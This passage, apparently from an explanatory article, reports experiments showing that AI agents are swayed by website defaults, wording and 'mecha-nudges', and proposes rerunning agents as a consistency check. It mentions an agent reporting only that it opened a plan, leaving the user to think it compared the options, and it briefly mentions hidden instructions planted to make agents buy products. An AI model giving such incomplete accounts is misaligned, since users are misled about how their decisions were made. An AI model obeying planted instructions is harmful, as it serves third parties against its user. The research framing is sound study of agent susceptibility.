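| Suggested by the system, but choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The wording could greatly change how an individual model responded to a default. One default was to take 26 tokens from the pool, a number that doesn't match any of the game's usual strategies. The small model Qwen3.5-9B chose it with a probability of 27% under the first wording, 90% under the second and 0% under the third. A test that used only one wording could have found the model either highly susceptible to the default or unaffected by it.

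The models had to answer without reasoning first, so agents that reason before acting may be less influenced by defaults. The measure's baseline is the same prompt without the default line, and the wording of that prompt may also influence the models' choices.

### How a website's arrangement reaches the user

If an agent follows a website's defaults, its user gets the result without seeing those defaults. Suppose agents chose between the bank's two savings plans the way the agents without reasoning chose groceries, keeping the pre-selected option 92% of the time. Then 92 in 100 would take plan A if it was pre-selected, and 8 in 100 would take it if plan B was. Delegating the decision would have increased the default's effect to 84 percentage points, from 45 when the bank's customers chose for themselves.

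A customer who fills in the form herself can notice the tick and wonder why it is there. If her agent fills it in and reports only that it has opened plan A, she may think that it compared the plans and found A better. In Dolan's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026), Cherep says that third parties could exploit this sensitivity, "leading to decisions that you might not have made otherwise". The EU AI Act uses similar wording, but it prohibits certain uses of AI systems, and it is less clear how it would treat an ordinary web page that sways somebody else's AI system.

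Sellers may already be adapting to agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* uses "mecha-nudges" to mean changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. It analyzes more than six million listings on the online marketplace Etsy and finds that, after the release of ChatGPT, listings contained more information that predicts which products language models select. Sellers may have done this deliberately or by copying successful competitors. A person might see nothing unusual on such a page, even if its wording strongly affects her agent.

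Developers can filter out some attacks on agents, such as hidden instructions to buy a particular product, but they can't filter out the way options are arranged in the same way. As Cherep puts it, nudges "will always exist", because every shop has to list its products in some order. An agent could ignore pre-selected boxes and satisfaction labels, but it would then miss any useful information they contain.

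One advantage of agents over people for measuring influence is that a developer can run an agent again with no memory of its first choice. The developer can show several copies of an agent the page with plan A ticked and several more the page with plan B ticked. If they all choose the same plan, the agent is a consistent chooser and the tick probably made no difference. If the copies choose whichever plan is ticked, the agent can ask the user to decide.

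This check costs extra computing and, like the bank's own experiments, misses any slant that both pages share.
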